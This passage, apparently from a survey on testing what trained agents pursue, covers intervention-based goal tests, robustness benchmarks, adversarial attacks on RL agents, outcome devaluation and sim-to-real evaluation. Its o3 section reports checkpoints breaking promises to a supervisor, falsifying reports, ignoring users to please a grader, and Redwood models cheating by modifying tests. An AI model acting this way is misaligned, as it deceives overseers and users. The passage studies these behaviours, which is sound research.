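The mouse can adapt to the change only if it is aware of it, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent settles on its policy, so the agent can take it into account. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, and the agent can't adapt to it. In the example, the mouse can learn about the worse ice by playing many episodes on it. If the tester changes the ice for a single episode after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will go right as usual.

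Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent under their definition, because once frozen it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent, since training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

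In this definition, adaptation usually means retraining. A frozen network with memory can also adjust during a run, but that is a separate ability. Such a network meets the definition if we count its policy as its current response to a picture, which changes, but not if we count it as the whole map from histories to actions, which stays the same. A tester should say which kind of adaptation a result refers to. If the mouse switches to left after being retrained on worse ice, that shows that its training process pursues cheese, but not what the original frozen mouse was pursuing.

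This definition also differs from the agents-and-devices test described earlier, which compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain an agent's path. Kenton and colleagues object that such tests use only a system's actual behavior, so they could misclassify the rock as an agent. The two approaches are useful for different questions, since a frozen policy can keep heading for the same place from many starting points, which is a goal-relevant disposition, and still be unable to adapt to reversed controls.

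Kenton and colleagues also describe how to test whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means. Suppose the tester gives the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, and the mouse knows this. If the mouse no longer changes its choice when the ice changes, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts its choice to reach the right-hand square, it has some other reason to be there.

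### Guaranteeing the outcome

The same idea can test whether an agent acted to bring about a particular outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, suggest guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent still has a reason to act as it did. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

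Their formal condition compares the policy the agent followed with another it could have followed. We fix the outcome at whatever it was under the actual policy. If the alternative would then give the agent at least as much expected utility as the actual policy did, the agent intended to cause the outcome. The condition also requires that fixing anything less would not have been enough, so side effects don't count as intended.

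For example, suppose a mouse gains 1 for getting cheese that is six steps away and loses 0.05 for each step. Walking there earns 0.7 and staying put earns nothing. If the tester guarantees that the mouse will get the cheese, staying put earns 1, which is better than walking, so the mouse intended to get the cheese. Suppose the mouse's footsteps also wake a cat in the next room, which makes no difference to the mouse. If the tester guarantees only that the cat wakes up, staying put still earns nothing, so walking is still better and waking the cat was a side effect.

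Agents can have several reasons for one action. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. To show that she intended all three, a tester may have to guarantee several outcomes at once. If the tester guarantees just one and the agent carries on as before, this shows only that the outcome wasn't a sufficient reason on its own. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible.

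The formal condition depends on the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world, which a tester usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when the tester guarantees that outcome. They prove the two versions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it chooses the best policy after every possible intervention. The proof also assumes the agent departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

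Few frozen networks come close to meeting the first assumption. In training, our mouse's episodes ended when it reached the cheese, so it has never been in a maze after eating. If the tester gives it the cheese at the start and lets the episode continue, the mouse may walk to the corner because it was heading for the corner all along, or because it doesn't recognise that it has eaten. It may also stand still because the new situation confuses it, which would look like evidence that it had wanted the cheese. The test works best on an agent that has learned to stop working for things it already has.

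Ward and colleagues apply their test to the CoinRun agents. They conclude that the agent trained with the coin at the end of the level didn't intend to get the coin, because it went on to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere easier to reach. An agent trained with coins in varied places did go for the coin, so they conclude that it intended to get it. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiments didn't quite guarantee that the agent would get the coin, because it still had to touch it. A stricter test would award the coin automatically and then let the level continue.

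Language models suit this test better because a tester can state the guarantee in the prompt. In one example, a user tells GPT-4 that they think they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call emergency services immediately and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 advises chewing a regular-strength aspirin if they aren't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was intended to get the user to seek medical help, since the advice changed once help was certain.

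Any added sentence might change a language model's answer, so the test needs a control, which another of their examples includes. They instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and didn't hint. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The two edits were almost identical in form, but only the one that achieved the goal removed the hints.

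The test can also give a misleading result. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The tester had guaranteed one outcome, the user knowing how to make C-4, and this changed GPT-4's behaviour. Taken literally, the behavioural definition therefore implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

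Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. In that case, the test is wrong, because GPT-4 couldn't have intended an outcome it didn't foresee. Or GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They allow that, under this second explanation, GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally.

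As with the apple, the tester could add a control sentence that names C-4 without guaranteeing the outcome, such as one in which the user says they know nothing about it. If GPT-4 refuses this request as well, naming the explosive is enough to explain the refusal. How the behaviour changes also matters. An agent that has got what it wanted should stop working to get it, as GPT-4 did with the banana, but it has no obvious reason to start opposing the request. The behavioural definition counts both responses as changes, so a tester should predict beforehand what the agent would do if the outcome no longer needed its help.

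### Worst-case scores

Most research on changed dynamics has a different aim, which is to make agents that keep working when conditions vary. Its standard framework is the robust Markov decision process, which dates from 2005. The designer doesn't know the exact transition rule that the agent will face, but assumes that it belongs to some set $\mathcal{T}$. The best policy is the one with the highest return under the worst rule in that set:

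$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. When the policy is frozen, a tester skips the maximisation and calculates only the minimum. This worst-case score measures how much disturbance the agent can tolerate.

The worst-case score doesn't measure what the agent is pursuing. Suppose the cheese is always in the upper right corner, and mice are tested on a firm floor, a slippery floor and a floor with delayed controls. One mouse seeks the cheese and reaches it 95%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. An equally skilled mouse that seeks the corner gets the same results, so both have a worst-case score of 60%. A clumsier mouse that seeks the cheese might have a worst-case score of 30%. Ranking the mice by this score would put the mouse with the wrong goal above one with the right goal.

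If we add a rule that makes the cheese slide to the left end of the crossbar while the mouse is walking, the corner-seeking mouse's score falls to zero, but so does the score of any mouse that gets stuck when the cheese moves. A high worst-case score can therefore rule out a proxy goal if the dynamics tested include some that separate it from the intended goal, but a low one can't show that the agent has a proxy goal, because it measures only how much reward the agent earned, not where it went.

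Training for tolerance often uses an adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second policy learns to apply forces that destabilize the agent while the agent learns to resist them, so the forces target the agent's current weaknesses. A later variant called RAP trains the agent against a population of adversaries, because an agent that has faced only one may be vulnerable to new ones.

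Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found that adversarial training didn't reliably help. She compared controllers trained with RARL and RAP against ordinary PPO and SAC on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The tests applied forces to the pole and added errors to the controllers' pushes and observations. Against random forces on the pole, the adversarially trained controllers did no better than the others. RARL did best with random errors in the pushes, but PPO was the most robust overall when a disturbance began suddenly and then persisted. In one test with a constant error of 4.5 newtons in the pushes, PPO kept the pole up and SAC didn't.

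The tolerance score was sometimes misleading. Glossop averaged the cost over the number of steps in a run, so a controller that dropped the pole quickly could score better than one that struggled for longer. SAC benefited from this in several tests. Testers should therefore watch some of the runs before drawing conclusions from the scores.

An adversary may not be necessary either. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues trained simulated robots while changing physical properties such as mass and friction to between 50% and 150% of their normal values. The changes were random for some robots and calculated to make others perform worse. Both groups became much more robust than robots trained under fixed conditions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the calculated changes worked substantially better than the random ones. They trained 15 agents of each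 type and kept only the best, because results varied so much between training runs.

### Disturbing the dynamics and the observations of the same agents

To find out which part of the loop an agent is most sensitive to, a tester has to disturb several parts while keeping the agent the same. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) did this with two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and with a car in the driving simulator TORCS. Its observation attacks used the fast gradient sign method to reduce the agent's reward. Its dynamics attacks changed the robots' masses and inertia, or the road's friction and bumps, by at most 10% to drive the agent into a particular bad state. Pan and colleagues searched for these changes either at random or with a trained attacker.

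| Task | Normal score | Score under observation attack | Distance from target state, random search | Distance from target state, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,257 | 980 | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 571 | 5.9 | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The observation attacks could change each input by up to 0.01 for the robots and 0.1 for the car, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can't use the table to say which kind of attack is worse, because one half measures lost reward and the other measures distance from a target. But the Hopper result is a useful warning. By changing the robot's body slightly, the attacker brought it almost exactly to a chosen state, much as attackers used false pictures to lead game-playing agents to chosen places.

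Newer benchmarks score every disturbance in the same way. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The models attempted 40 simulated tasks under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 episodes including undisturbed runs. Each task's goal and success check stayed the same throughout.

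The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of episodes without disturbances, but only 40% to 63% with them. The table shows how much of their normal success rate the models kept on average, depending on what the researchers disturbed.

| Disturbed part of the loop | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|
| Objects in the scene and how they move | 73.8% |
| Execution of actions | 60.8% |
| Written instructions | 56.4% |
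| Camera images | 55.4% |
| The robot's sense of its own position | 54.0% |

The models thus performed better under changes to the world than under changes to their inputs, but the averages combine quite different disturbances. The models kept 48% of their normal success when their actions were delayed and 70% when some commands were dropped, and delay was the more damaging for every model. They also kept 70% when the way objects moved was changed. Covering part of the camera's view did the most damage, leaving them with 33%.

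An earlier study of similar robots came to the opposite conclusion about actions. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several models under 17 disturbances and found them most fragile to changes in their actions. Noise equal to 2.5% of the largest allowed action reduced the success rate of one model, π0, to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. They suggest that this is because such models learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, so a small error takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another error.

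The two studies tested different models and different disturbances. Guo and colleagues included sudden spikes and reversed actions, for instance, while Chen and colleagues included delays and dropped commands. A ranking of the most fragile parts of the loop also depends partly on how strongly the researchers chose to disturb each one, because there is no natural way to equate an amount of action noise with an amount of blur.

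We can't tell from either ranking whether the robots had the wrong goal, because both studies recorded only whether the robot completed its task. For example, when Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instructions, the success rate of the model OpenVLA-OFT fell to 0.4% of its normal level. The model may have competently carried out something the extra text suggested, or it may have moved the robot aimlessly. To find out which, a tester would have to record which object the robot reached for and what it did with it.

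## Changing what is rewarded

Scores depend on what the tester rewards, but a frozen, memoryless policy acts the same whatever its actions earn. A change of reward can affect a trained agent's behaviour in four cases:

- The agent keeps learning, so new rewards change its weights.
- It receives reward as an input, as when a screen shows its latest score.
- It plans with a model of reward, and the change reaches that model.
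- It holds beliefs about what earns a high score, and those beliefs change.

Resuming training with the reward in the upper left corner measures how easily training can redirect the mouse. If the mouse turns left in 1% of episodes, it needs about 100 episodes on average to first find the new reward. The retrained mouse has different weights from the deployed one, and training could have produced it from a mouse that sought cheese or from one that sought the right-hand corner. Retraining is informative about a deployed agent mainly when that agent keeps learning after deployment, because how it adapts is then part of what people are using.

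A mouse with frozen weights that sees its reward can try one corner, see a zero and walk to the other. If it trained in mazes where either corner might be rewarded, it may be using the number only to work out which task it has, and the test then measures that skill. To find out whether the mouse pursues the number itself, the tester could add a switch that raises the displayed reward but is placed away from the cheese.

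If the agent is a planner, the tester can edit its reward model and check whether it plans a sensible route to the newly valuable place, which measures how much its plans depend on that model. Editing stored value estimates may have no effect. The frozen CoinRun policy, for example, never used its critic's estimates, so editing them would not have changed its behaviour. The last case, editing an agent's beliefs about scoring, measures how much its behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader wants, and it matters most for language models.

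### Making a food unattractive

Psychologists had to solve a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or it may have formed a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these explanations with a method now called outcome devaluation. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then made one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection that causes nausea. When they gave the rats the lever again, without delivering any food, the rats pressed less if they had learned to dislike the food they used to earn than if they had learned to dislike the other food.

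The test omits the food because even a rat acting from habit would gradually learn to stop pressing if each press still produced the unpleasant food. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is unpleasant. Pressing also declines because it no longer produces food, so the experiment needs the rats with an aversion to the other food for comparison.

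In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Making the food unattractive reduced pressing in the first group but not detectably in the second. The extra practice seems to have turned an action aimed at food into a habit. This effect is harder to produce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

A rat may keep pressing the lever because it still wants the food or out of habit, so experimenters also offer it the food directly. If the rat refuses to eat, habit is the better explanation. A tester who changes an agent's beliefs about reward needs a similar check that the agent has adopted the new belief.

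### Changed rewards and changed routes

Rats that stop pressing must know something about where the action leads, but they could store that knowledge in more than one way. Ida Momennejad and colleagues investigated this in people in 2017, using sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. For example, one path might run from A to C to E, where the reward is 10, and another from B to D to F, where the reward is 1. A learner who has seen both paths should prefer to start at A.

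The learner then sees only the second half of each path, starting from C or D, after one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the reward is now 1 at E and 10 at F. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same, but C now leads to F and D to E. Either change makes B the better start. The learner must then choose between A and B. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that participants have not been back to the starting points since the change, so they can't have learned the answer by trying them. Keeping participants away from A and B serves the same purpose as omitting the food.

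A learner without a model stores a single value for each state, learned from experience. It has stored 10 for A and 1 for B, and it doesn't revise either value until it passes through A or B again.

Another kind of learner uses a successor representation, which stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

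$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(s_t=s')\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where $I$ is 1 if the learner is in state $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then $V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,r(s')$, with $r(s')$ the reward in $s'$. With no discounting, the row for A contains a 1 for each of A, C and E, so $V(A)=r(E)$. When the reward at E drops to 1, the value of A drops with it. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals value several kinds of reward, explains that this needs no new experience of the path because $M$ is still correct.

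A changed route is harder for this learner. Visiting C again corrects the row for C, but the row for A still predicts a visit to E. The learner therefore values C at 1 and A at 10, even though A leads only to C. A planner with a full model avoids this mistake because it stores each link separately and, when choosing, follows the links from A to C to F.

| Learner | Values after the rewards swap | Values after the routes swap |
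|---|---|---|
| Without a model | A 10, B 1 | A 10, B 1 |
| Successor representation | A 1, B 10 | A 10, B 1 |
| Full model | A 1, B 10 | A 1, B 10 |

Momennejad and colleagues analysed data from 58 people, who played 20 games each. The players changed their preferences most after reward revaluation, less after transition revaluation, and hardly at all in control games where nothing changed. No row of the table fits this pattern. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with some step-by-step planning. People also took longer to answer after transition revaluation, which would make sense if they were planning more.

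But perhaps people plan with a full model and learn about rewards more quickly than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a 2026 study, simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. Momennejad and colleagues addressed this possibility in a second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle. Suppose the left door leads to a choice between prizes of 0 and 5, and the right door leads to a prize of 10. People learn to go right. If the prize of 0 then becomes 20, they should switch to the left. Only a reward has changed, so a planner that learns rewards quickly would switch. A successor representation would not, because it still predicts that going left ends at the 5. People switched about as rarely as after transition revaluation, and less often than after reward revaluation.

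These patterns show how a learner stores its knowledge, which affects what a tester can conclude about its goals. Someone who still chooses A after the routes swap gets the smaller reward of 1. They may be relying on an outdated prediction of where A leads, so the choice doesn't show that they now prefer the smaller reward.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

During training, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that has learned to please the grader behaves like one that does what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what models believe about the grader, without rewarding any new behaviour.

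Each model trained on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In half of them, the grader preferred one style of Python code, for example list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression. In the other half, users preferred an alternative, such as for-loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

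Højmark and colleagues had first tried describing one party at a time, but models drew conclusions about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. If $R$ is the share of answers that use style $f$, the measure is

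$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants } f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants the alternative}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, and the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The logit prevents a style that a model uses almost always or almost never from hiding a real effect.

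To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had shifted this copy towards users without reversing that preference. The measure is therefore better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party it favours.

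The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three code styles, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints, with a probability of growth that rounded to 1.000 for all three pairings. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, although the probability of growth was still 0.98 for users against EU law. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, however, the preference for the grader over users had probably shrunk.

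Højmark and colleagues then replaced code style with honesty. In this test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

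| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint was clearly able both to finish the task and to keep its promise, so a breakdown can't explain the difference. In one transcript, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership valued honesty, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke the promise.

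### Whether the documents changed more than beliefs

Each measurement comes from a copy trained on millions of words about graders and their preferences, and this training may have changed the disposition the researchers wanted to measure. The honesty test gives direct evidence of a side effect. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, even the set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the discussion of honesty made both copies more honest.

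Comparing the two copies cancels any effect they share, such as a general increase in honesty. It doesn't cancel an increase in how much they care about graders, because that would widen the gap between them. But every checkpoint read the same documents, so the documents could explain the gap's growth from 16 points to 78 only if they changed later checkpoints more. The objection is therefore stronger against using the 78 points as a measure of the original late checkpoint than against the trend.

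Højmark and colleagues looked for explanations. All four checkpoints could state the new beliefs accurately when asked, so the later ones hadn't simply learned them better, but the later ones brought up the beliefs more often while reasoning. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the preference for the grader still grew, though this filter left very few answers from the early checkpoint. The trend also persisted among answers with reasoning of similar length.

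Other evidence suggests that the method detects something that was there before the models were trained on the documents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by modifying the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Both cheating versions continued to cheat after being trained on the documents.

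Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models before and after training on the documents using a broad set of unrelated prompts. A tester could check the objection more directly by training a copy on equally long documents that discuss graders without attributing any preferences to them. If that copy then responded more strongly than the original to a grader's preference stated in a prompt, the documents would have increased its sensitivity to graders.

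Memory also complicates this measure. In their reasoning on the four original sets of coding tasks, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what users, leaders or EU law preferred, only what the grader preferred. A model that uses single quotes because it remembers only the grader's preference hasn't knowingly chosen the grader over anyone. It may remember that preference because it cares about the grader, but the measure can't establish that. The promise test has less of this problem because the model can see the promise when it decides.

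A model that clearly prefers the grader may still have any of several motives. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified, and the measure counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

The trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt to find it elsewhere, applied the method to Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could also come from a poor setup. They had to revise their own documents and training settings many times to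 get reliable results.

### Stating the reward in the prompt

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues did this in several tests of the same o3 checkpoints. In one, the user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. In a transcript they selected, the late checkpoint noticed the conflict and deliberately ignored the user. A model that gives an even number isn't just using the reward to work out its task, because the user has already stated the task.

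They also added conflicting code preferences from two parties to ordinary Python questions. When they instructed a model to please one party above all, its code followed that party's stated preference, so the test can detect a strong preference for one party. The o3 checkpoints also leaned towards the grader, but many ignored the added text unless they were also instructed to think about it. The lean towards the grader did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, and it shrank on many comparisons.

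Højmark and colleagues trust the results from the documents over those from the prompts, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during training and only the documents showed this. That reason is weak, since the experiment was meant to test whether reward-seeking increased. A better reason is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about the purpose of the test. It was also generally less responsive to instructions in its prompt, which would shrink the gap regardless of how graders' preferences affected it. The prompt results also depended on where the text appeared. The o3 checkpoints responded most when it was in the user's message, while GPT-5.5 responded most when it was in the developer's instructions. A tester who states a reward in a prompt should therefore vary where the statement appears and measure how well the agent follows an equally prominent instruction unrelated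 to reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking did grow during o3's training, something must have made it more successful than other ways of earning reward. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. Let $s$ be 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

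$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(w,s).$$

If 10% of answers show a trait and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation behind this calculation on small language models, using a trait that the reward function ignored but that tended to accompany good answers. The equation closely matched the trait's spread. It also implies that a trait can't spread if no answer shows it, however useful it would be.

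In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework, trait selection decomposition, to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If training consists of 1,000 updates in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 1,000 times. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, each such trick can earn reward only 10 times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can still earn it 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

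The same reasoning favours any strategy that works widely, including doing what the user asked. Variety favours reward-seeking over doing what the user asked only if reward-seeking is easier to learn or earns more reward, for instance because some graders accept answers that users wouldn't.

Varied training largely fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but reward-seeking is harder to remove this way. Designers can add an environment where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants. But if they then reward what the user wants, the two no longer differ, and a reward-seeker that realises this will do what the user wants to get the reward.

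## Testing robots in simulation and in the world

Interventions take much more time and effort on a physical robot than in a game. Someone has to put the objects back after every run and stop the arm before it breaks anything, and each robot can do only one run at a time. Most robot tests therefore take place in simulators, which can repeat a scene exactly while the tester changes one thing. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a collection of simulated scenes that copy two common robot set-ups. Tests in SIMPLER ran about seven times as fast as on the real robots. Simulation also allows tests that would be dangerous on hardware, such as placing a person's hand beside the object the robot must grab.

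### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent behaves in simulation and in the physical world. It can make a good policy fail in the simulator. When Li and colleagues replayed commands recorded on a real arm, the simulated arm failed to grasp a drinks can until they adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints. The arm's appearance also affected results. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded while the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one version recoloured to match the real arm.

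The gap between simulation and the world can also hide failures. If a simulated gripper holds on to everything it touches, the tester will never see the robot drop a slippery cup. Policies trained in a simulator may even learn to exploit such flaws.

Either error can mislead a tester about the robot's goals. If poor rendering makes an orange can look red, a robot told to fetch the red can may pick up the orange one even though it has the right goal. If the simulated robot drops a cup when the real one would have reached for the wrong cup, the tester will see clumsiness and miss a possible proxy goal.

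### Two checks on a simulated test

One check is whether the simulator ranks policies as real trials do. Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ on the real robot and $S_i$ its success rate in simulation, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ over all the policies. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

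which is 1 when the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. It can change a lot through chance alone when the policies are about equally good. Li and colleagues therefore added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, it takes the simulator's worst mistake in comparing that policy with another, measured by the real difference between the two, and then averages over the $N$ policies:

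$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

Suppose three policies are tested on a real robot and in two simulators, with these success rates:

| | A | B | C | Pearson $r$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 60% | 55% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 50% | 30% | 35% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Simulator 2 | 40% | 50% | 30% | 0.19 | 0.13 |

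Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order, so the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) is 0.5 for both. But Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which differ by only 5 points in reality, and its MMRV is $(0+0.05+0.05)/3$. Simulator 2 would lead a developer to choose B over A and lose 20 points. Neither measure penalises a simulator whose success rates are all too low.

The other check is whether a change that causes a failure in simulation causes the same failure on the real robot. Most studies run a weaker test, checking only whether the changes that lower the success rate most in simulation also lower it most on the real robot. Moving a cup might lower the success rate by 40 percentage points in both settings, even though the simulated robot drops the cup and the real one reaches for where the cup used to be.

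### Paired tests in physics simulators

SIMPLER did well on the ranking check. For six policies on three kinds of task, the average correlation with real trials was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by how closely they predicted recorded human demonstrations, which needs no simulator, gave a correlation of only 0.308.

Li and colleagues then changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects for two policies. In both simulation and reality, moving the camera or changing the table texture hurt performance most. New patterned table tops lowered success by 24% in the simulator and 25% on the real robot. Octo-Base had also been unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm in simulation, so the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper. As predicted, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of a policy that had done well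 in simulation.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that an automated test on a real robot agreed better with human-run trials than SIMPLER did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulated benchmarks, using five policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. For each policy, it also scaled the damage from each kind of change so that the least harmful kind scored 0 and the most harmful scored 1. The table shows the averages.

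| Test setting | Rank correlation with real trials | Lighting and image quality | Wording of instruction | Object layout | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Real robot | | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

REALM came closest on both checks. The real trials used a different robot from the two that SIMPLER simulates, so SIMPLER's low score here doesn't overturn the 2024 result. The rankings are also uncertain because each real success rate comes from about 45 runs. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is around 7 points, so similar policies could easily swap ranks by chance. The scaled scores don't show how much a change hurt performance, because every policy's most harmful change counts as 1 whether it lowered success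 by 2 points or 80.

Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator results were a worse guide to which changes do the most harm than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulator's simple scenes. Fine-tuning also changes a policy's weights, so it can remove a mistake that the original policy would still make.

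### Testing inside a video model

Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work, and soft objects and liquids are especially hard to simulate. A learned video simulator predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movements. The policy responds to the predicted images with new movements, and the loop repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) checked such a simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the starting images and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target the most ($r=0.86$). In the videos, many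 of the failures with unfamiliar targets seemed to happen because the robot went for a more familiar object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it approached a banana.

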